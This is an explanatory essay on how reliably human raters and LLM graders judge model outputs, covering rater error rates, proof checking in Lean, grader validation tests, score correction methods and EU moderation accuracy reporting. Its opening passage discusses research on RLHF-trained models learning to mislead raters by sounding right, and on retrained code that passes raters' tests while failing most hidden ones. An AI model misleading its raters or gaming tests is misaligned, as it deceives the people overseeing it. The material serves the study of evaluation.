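These figures are weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than they appear. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that training had cut the reading passages very short. In 86–88% of cases, the model received too little of the passage to work out the answer. The reward model received none of it, so it could only score arguments on whether they sounded plausible.

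Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, using full passages and a newer model. The share of correct answers rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Part of the original result therefore depended on the older model or other details of the set-up. They also found that the training process had cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they did not repeat the programming experiment or the tests with human raters. The original study's first author told them that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole passage either.

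Even if the criticism is right, the raters did accept more wrong outputs from the retrained models, which shows that a rater's accuracy can depend heavily on the model. But the criticism undermines the claim that RLHF normally has this effect, because a model given the full passage can improve its score by answering correctly. A model that can't find the right answer can improve its score only by sounding right, so the danger is probably greatest on tasks where neither the model nor the raters can work out the answer.

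### Why old error rates may not fit a new model

Raters can become less accurate when a developer releases a new model, even if their skills stay the same. Suppose a rater catches 90% of blatantly harmful answers and 40% of subtly harmful ones, and wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers. The developer then improves the model, mostly by removing blatant harms.

| Out of 1,000 answers | Old model | New model |
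| --- | --- | --- |
| Blatantly harmful | 40 | 4 |
| Subtly harmful | 10 | 10 |
| True harmful share | 5.0% | 1.4% |
| Rater's sensitivity | 80% | 54% |
| Share that the rater flags | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Corrected harmful share, assuming 80% sensitivity | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| Kappa between two such raters | 0.56 | 0.17 |

The new model really is safer, but the corrected score is about a third too low. The old kappa no longer applies either.

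Wen and colleagues measured how raters' accuracy changed between versions of a model. Depending on the task and reward, 71% to 90% of raters made more errors when judging the retrained model, so the change was not due to a few gullible raters.

Moderators face the same problem when users invent a new spelling for a banned slur. A reviewer who did well on last year's posts may miss it until the platform updates its reviewer training. Facebook's weekly audits used current decisions, so auditors could catch a new form of evasion quickly if they recognised it. Evaluators of language models release results less often and don't need a weekly check, but they should measure raters' error rates again whenever they test a new model version or substantially change the questions.

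Measuring sensitivity, the share of harmful answers that are correctly flagged, takes more expert time as models get safer. To estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 percentage points, evaluators need about 62 answers that experts have confirmed as harmful. If 5% of answers are harmful, experts must read about 1,230 randomly chosen answers to find that many, which takes about 62 hours at three minutes each. If 1.4% are harmful, they must read about 4,400, which takes 220 hours.

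Reusing 62 harmful answers from the old model would be much cheaper, but it would only show whether the raters had changed. In the example, the raters would still catch 80% of the old model's harmful answers while missing almost half of the new model's.

### Breaking the task into parts

Raters who can't judge a whole output may be able to judge parts of it. *IMProofBench* offers some support for this, because experts agreed far more often about a proof's final result than about its reasoning. But a proof with a correct final result can still be invalid.

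Small checks also produce false alarms. A rater who wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps will object to at least one step in 63% of valid 100-step proofs. Somebody then has to recheck each objection.

The most serious flaw in an output may lie in how its parts connect. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering and supplied code to reproduce their results. One of them tried a few signals for detecting a certain kind of change in data, found that none worked, and concluded that no working signal existed. A rater who only checked that the code ran and the numbers matched would have passed the agent's paper, but an expert saw that the conclusion didn't follow.

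### Machine-checked proofs and tests

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. If a proof passes, nobody has to rely on a rater to judge whether each step follows from the last. Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October release had been written in Lean.

A person still has to check that the Lean statement is the one mathematicians wanted to prove. Lean would accept a proof that every even number both above 10 and below 10 is the sum of two primes, because no such numbers exist. Real mismatches can be far harder to spot. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

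The written paper and the Lean code can also contain different proofs, so a mathematician who reads the paper can't assume that Lean has checked its argument. In September 2026, OpenAI published a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the written proof with the Lean version and finds that they split up a key expression differently. The Lean version also doesn't use an outside result that the written proof cites. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, whose team documented a mismatch, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

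Lean doesn't check whether a result is new. Scientific American reports that a result from OpenAI's model Astra was less original than it first seemed, because its key step combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019.

Automatic tests can help check programs, but they cover only the cases somebody thought to include. In one example from Wen and colleagues, the retrained model's program passed every test the raters wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. A program from the original model passed 58.3% of the full set, and its clearer structure made its mistake easier to find. The audit of SWE-bench Verified found that tests can also reject correct code.

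### Critiques written by models

A language model can read a long proof or transcript in full and point a rater to possible errors. The AI reviewers that the research agents used raised many of the criticisms that human experts later made. But they listed the most damaging criticisms alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents' own automated reviewer never recommended acceptance. Both of the agents' papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the AI reviews were negative because of the papers' quality or would have been negative for any paper.

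Judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* graded several hundred proofs before the researchers began showing them an AI-written summary of each one. Agreement between judges did not change significantly, which the researchers took as a sign that the summaries had not biased the grading. Agreement alone can't establish this, and a better test would be to have judges grade randomly chosen proofs with errors that experts had already confirmed.

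Asking another model may not settle a disagreement between a model and a human. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a rule that passed a proof only if all three AI judgements were favourable gave a different verdict from a human grader on 121 of 1,000 proofs. The researchers gave 40 of these proofs to GPT-5.5 without the earlier verdicts, and it agreed with the human grader on 22 (55%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 40% to 69%). Some disputes depended on whether a solution could cite a well-known theorem without proving it, which the rubric has to settle.

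Critiques are most useful when they point to something a rater can verify, such as a sign error on a particular line. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) recommends using its automated grader alongside human checks. The grader's average scores for 14 models correlated strongly with experts' scores (0.93 to 0.96), but a correlation between averages can be high even if many individual grades are wrong.

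### Waiting for later outcomes

Mistakes that raters miss can come to light later, when mathematicians try to build on a result, a program fails in use, or a patient who followed bad advice falls ill. OpenAI has promised to publish corrections to its AI-generated math manuscripts as new versions and keep the old ones public, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Evaluators could use that record to learn which kinds of error the first readers missed.

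OpenAI had withdrawn or revised 17 of the 722 manuscripts (2.4%) within days. This figure is not an error rate, because readers can report errors only in papers they have read and understood, so errors in an unreadable paper may go uncorrected for years.

Publication can sometimes wait until experts are satisfied. In late October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of another famous problem, on the mathematical foundations of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists is holding back the 1,147-page proof until they are convinced. A developer that wants to release a model can't wait for years of outcomes. It can compare its raters' old labels with what happened after an earlier release, but the resulting error rates will describe that earlier model.

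## Human labels as the standard for automated graders

Many evaluators now use a language model to grade other models' outputs, since it can read thousands of answers in the time a person needs for a few. People label only a sample, which the evaluators use to decide whether to trust the grader. A mistake in that sample can do more damage than one in ordinary labelling, because it affects how the evaluators treat every label the grader produces.

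The usual check has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of outputs, leaving out any that helped the evaluators write the grader's instructions.
2. Have at least two people label each output separately, without seeing the grader's verdicts.
3. Adjudicate the disagreements to get reference labels.
4. Run the grader with exactly the settings planned for the real evaluation, and compare its labels with the reference labels.

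Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, compared two groups' labels on 2,458 items. Each item paired a model's output with one yes-or-no criterion from a rubric. The outputs were research reports, averaging 7,100 tokens (words or parts of words), and transcripts of coding agents, averaging 49,400. Professional annotators, hired after a pilot test, and an internal group each labelled every item. The two groups agreed on 90.44% of the items (kappa 0.808), and the researchers rechecked the evidence for the other 235 or so. The labelling took about 500 hours.

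The next table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a grader's accuracy on criteria that were met and its accuracy on criteria that were not. The coding agents met 83% of their criteria, so a grader that passed everything would have an ordinary accuracy of 83% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

| Who labelled | Research reports | Coding transcripts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hired annotators | 95.4% | 94.8% |
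| Internal group | 93.6% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 | 51.6% | 61.7% |

In both columns, the best grader falls between the two groups of people, so whether it is "as good as a human" depends on which group it is compared with.

The comparison also favours the people. When the two groups agreed, their shared label became the reference label, so neither could be marked wrong. When they disagreed, exactly one was marked right. Their rate of agreement therefore fixed their average ordinary accuracy at 95.2%, however accurate their labels really were. A grader that correctly labelled an item both groups got wrong would be marked wrong.

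Peng and colleagues also removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify. That is sensible when building a test of graders, but people and automated graders would both probably do worse on a rubric that kept such criteria.

### What to compare a grader with

Evaluators often compare a grader with a single person's labels and look for high agreement. In the running example, a perfect grader would disagree with one rater on the 29 of 1,000 answers that the rater mislabeled. Kappa between them would be 0.72, so an evaluator who required at least 0.80 would reject the perfect grader.

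A fairer standard is how well the raters agree with each other. Kappa between two of the invented raters is 0.52, so a grader that also reaches 0.52 with each of them agrees with them about as well as another person would. If the grader reaches 0.65, it may be more accurate than the raters, or it may share some of their mistakes.

How closely a grader appears to agree with people also depends on the statistic used. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025) had older language models rate the relevance of legal documents from 1 to 4 and compared the ratings with people's. GPT-4o gave the same rating as people 56% of the time. Its kappa was 0.35, but it scored 0.78 on a weighted statistic related to Gwet's AC1, which they recommend for lopsided ratings. Part of the gap arises because the weighted statistic gives partial credit for near misses and plain kappa gives none. LLaMA2-70B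 gave the same rating as people only 26% of the time, yet its rank correlation with them was 0.68, close to GPT-4o's 0.73. Such a grader may be useful for ranking documents but not for deciding which ones score at least 3.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison with other raters into a formal test. It requires at least three people who have labelled the same items, and works as follows for categories:

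1. Set one rater aside.
2. For each item, count how many of the remaining raters agree with the grader and how many agree with the absent rater. Whichever has more support wins the item, and a tie counts as a win for both.
3. Calculate the share of items that the grader won and the share that the absent rater won.
4. Test whether the grader's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance. The allowance reflects the time and money that software saves. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 if the raters are crowd workers and 0.2 if they are experts.
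5. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The grader passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

The test avoids the bias in favour of people described above, because neither the grader nor the absent rater influences the labels used to judge them. But it still treats the remaining raters as the standard, so a grader scores higher when it misses the same things they do.

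The test can also pass a useless grader when harm is rare. Suppose three of the hypothetical raters label a set in which 5% of the answers are harmful, and the grader marks every answer harmless. The grader loses an item only when all three raters flag the answer, which happens 2.6% of the time, so it wins 97.4% of items, compared with 98.0% for the absent rater. With the smallest suggested allowance, the grader needs to beat only 88.0%, and it would almost certainly do so with as few as 100 answers.

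On the harmful answers alone, the same grader would win 49% of items and the absent rater would win 97%, so the grader would fail. Evaluators who care about a rare harm should therefore run the test separately on answers specialists have confirmed as harmful, and also check how often the grader flags harmless answers.

A grader can also match a human rater's total while making more mistakes about which answers are harmful. One that catches 25 of the 50 harmful answers and wrongly flags 34 harmless ones reports 5.9% harmful, the same as an ordinary rater, but it misses half of the harmful answers instead of a fifth. A developer who used its labels to find and fix harmful answers would leave many more of them unfixed.

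### Graders that contradict themselves

Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so a grader can give the same answer different labels on different runs. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three models judge whether summaries were factually consistent with their articles, running each model three times. The table shows how consistent each model's labels were across runs (Krippendorff's alpha) and how well they matched human labels (balanced accuracy).

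| Grader | Agreement with itself | Accuracy of one run | Majority of three runs | Randomness switched off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a smaller version | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Switching off the randomness makes a grader give the same verdict each time, but it didn't make these graders more accurate. Taking the majority verdict from three runs helped slightly. The models were less consistent when they chose the better of two chatbot conversations or called a tie. Even Qwen3, the most consistent, gave the same verdict on all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

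When Peng and colleagues reran six graders on coding transcripts, the standard deviation of each grader's overall score was between 0.25 and 1.08 percentage points. The graders were fairly small models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be steadier. Individual labels can change between runs even when the overall score is stable, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Most of the benefit of majority voting came within three to five runs, but more runs can't correct a mistake that the grader makes every time.

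The way evaluators prompt a grader can change its score by more than chance would. When told to pass a criterion only if it was explicitly and completely fulfilled, one model scored 11.8 points higher on coding transcripts and another scored 9.2 points lower. Every model tested also did worse on these transcripts when it had to judge four or five criteria at once, often by more than 10 points. If evaluators validate a grader on one criterion at a time and then give it five at once to save money, the validation no longer applies.

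### Whether different graders make the same mistakes

Evaluators can combine graders from different companies in the hope that one will catch another's mistakes. Peng and colleagues compared the mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. On average, two graders' mistakes overlapped by only 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for coding transcripts. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict with coding transcripts, for instance by treating optional steps as required, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps.

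This helps evaluators who combine graders, but the errors are not independent. If overlap means the share of items both graders got wrong, out of all items at least one got wrong, then independent errors at these graders' error rates would overlap by about 4% and 7%. The actual overlap is about three or four times as large. Some items may be hard for every model. Others may have wrong reference labels, in which case every grader that answered correctly would be marked wrong.

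### Correcting a large automated score with a small human sample

Evaluators can use an imperfect grader if they correct its score. Suppose a grader flags 8.0% of 20,000 answers as harmful. The evaluators draw another 1,000 answers at random from the same source and obtain reference labels for them, all assumed correct for now. Fifty of these answers are harmful. The grader flags 40 of the 50 and 38 of the 950 harmless ones, or 7.8% of the sample.

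One option is to apply the Rogan–Gladen formula used earlier for human raters. The grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 4%, so the corrected share is (0.08 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.76, or 5.3%.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), doesn't require separate error rates. For an average or a percentage, the formula is:

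corrected score = grader's average on the large set + average of (human label − grader's label) on the sample

Here, a harmful label counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0. In the sample, the grader labels 7.8% of outputs harmful, while humans label 5.0% harmful. The grader's figure is 2.8 points too high, so the corrected score is 8.0% − 2.8% = 5.2%.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the second term. Its variance is the variance of the differences between human and grader labels divided by the sample size, or 0.0472 / 1,000. The large set adds only 0.0736 / 20,000. The square root of the sum, multiplied by 1.96, gives a 95% margin of error of ±1.4 percentage points.

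| Method | Estimated harmful share | 95% margin, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grader alone | 8.0% | ±0.4 |
| Human sample alone | 5.0% | ±1.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 5.3% | ±1.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5.2% | ±1.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference, weighted | 5.1% | ±1.1 |

The grader's estimate on its own looks precise but is badly wrong. The two basic corrections give estimates no more precise than the 1,000 human labels alone, because the grader makes 48 mistakes per 1,000 answers, almost as many as there are harmful answers.

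The last row uses a later version of the method that gives the grader less weight when it is less informative. With a weight of 0.48, the estimate is 5.0% + 0.48 × (8.0% − 7.8%) = 5.1%. This improves precision as much as adding about 570 human labels. A better grader would help much more. If it missed only five harmful answers per 1,000 and wrongly flagged five harmless ones, even the basic version would have a margin of 0.7 points, which would otherwise take about 3,800 human labels.

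### When the correction goes wrong

Both methods require the human-labelled sample to represent the large set, but in different ways. The formula for prediction-powered inference assumes that evaluators draw the sample at random from the same source as the large set. The Rogan–Gladen correction only requires the grader to have the same sensitivity and false-positive rate in both sets, so evaluators can add harmful answers to the sample to measure sensitivity better.

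Suppose the evaluators' raters read only English, but half of the 20,000 answers are in other languages, where the grader wrongly flags 10% of harmless answers, compared with 4% in English. If 5% of answers are harmful in every language, the grader will flag about 10.7% of the 20,000. Prediction-powered inference would then estimate that 7.9% are harmful, and the Rogan–Gladen correction would estimate 8.8%. The English sample would not reveal the problem. Drawing the sample only from answers that the grader flagged would be worse, because it would contain none of the harmful answers the grader missed.

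Mistakes in the human labels cause a different problem, because the corrections move the grader's score towards what the human raters would have reported. Suppose a perfect grader flags 5.0% of 1,000 answers as harmful, and the evaluators check it against one ordinary rater, who flags 5.9%. Measured against this rater's labels, the grader's sensitivity is only 68%, since it flags 40 of the 59 answers that the rater flagged. Both methods then change the score from the true rate of 5.0% to 5.9%.

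Errors shared by all raters have the opposite effect. If 20 of the 50 harmful answers look harmless to every rater, even after adjudication, the harmful share in the reference labels will be 3%. Both corrections will then lower the perfect grader's score to about 3%, and a larger sample will make the wrong figure look more certain. Evaluators with a limited budget may therefore do better to have specialists from different backgrounds label 500 answers carefully than to have one ordinary rater label 2,000.

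### Accuracy reporting under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act creates a similar problem for online platforms. It requires them to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, but it doesn't specify how to calculate accuracy, which posts to test or whose labels to treat as correct.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, propose that platforms report precision, the share of removed posts that broke the rules, and recall, which is another name for sensitivity. They argue, partly on legal grounds, that wrongful removals, which lower precision, interfere with freedom of expression, and that missed hate speech, which lowers recall, undermines the right to non-discrimination.

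They also show why ordinary accuracy is not enough. They built a crude filter that removed online comments containing any of ten keywords, and tested it on 1.7 million comments, 5.9% of them toxic. The filter caught 33% of the toxic comments, and 58% of the comments it removed were toxic. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, but a filter that removed nothing would have reached 94%.

Platforms at first chose their own indicators. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the first half of that year, used the share of automated actions that the company later reversed. This was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. For ordinary Facebook posts, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The combined rate was lower than the rate for any language, probably because it also covers other actions, such as removing accounts. Meta acknowledges that reversals are only an approximate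 indicator of accuracy.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common format for these reports, and the first ones to use it cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci explain in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) that platforms must now report accuracy, precision and recall, both overall and for each official EU language. Davy argues that the regulation standardised the format of the reports but not the definitions of the metrics.

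The published figures suggest that platforms still measure different things. If all three figures describe the same set of items, they also reveal what share of that set broke the rules:

share = (1 − accuracy) / [1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

The last column of the table applies this formula to the figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of rule-breaking items |
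| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | Roughly 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | No possible value |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |

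(Facebook's and Instagram's accuracy is rounded.)

YouTube's software apparently caught about one in 670 violations, yet its accuracy was 98.9%. TikTok's lower accuracy doesn't show that its software is worse. Nearly all the items behind its figures seem to have broken the rules, so they are very unlikely to be a random sample of what people post. Its recall may therefore be a poor measure of how well the software catches violations that nobody had flagged. Snapchat's figures can't all describe one set of items, because its precision and recall would imply an accuracy of at least about 89%. The figures may be averages over different countries or types of content.

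The 99.2% accuracy TikTok reported for the first half of 2025 is not directly comparable with its later figure, which appears sharply lower. The earlier figure counted only successful appeals as errors, and the company first included removed comments in the second half of the year. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, TikTok also said 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions were later confirmed as accurate, which matches its reported precision.

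Few platforms met the language requirement. Facebook and Instagram reported figures for all 24 official languages and X for seven, while Pinterest gave no breakdown. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead. Readers can't tell from a Belgian figure, for example, whether the software makes more mistakes in Dutch than in French.

Recall is the hardest of the three figures to measure because someone has to look for violations among everything the software left up. Wei and colleagues suggest using a second piece of software to group those posts by how likely they are to break the rules. People then label a random sample from each group, with more labels where the outcome is less certain, and the platform weights the results by group size. If the second piece of software is poor, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased, because people still make the final decisions. In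 the test with online comments, 4.1% of the comments that the filter left up were toxic. Estimating this share to within a fifth of its value would take about 2,250 labels with simple random sampling, and the best version of their method needed about half as many.
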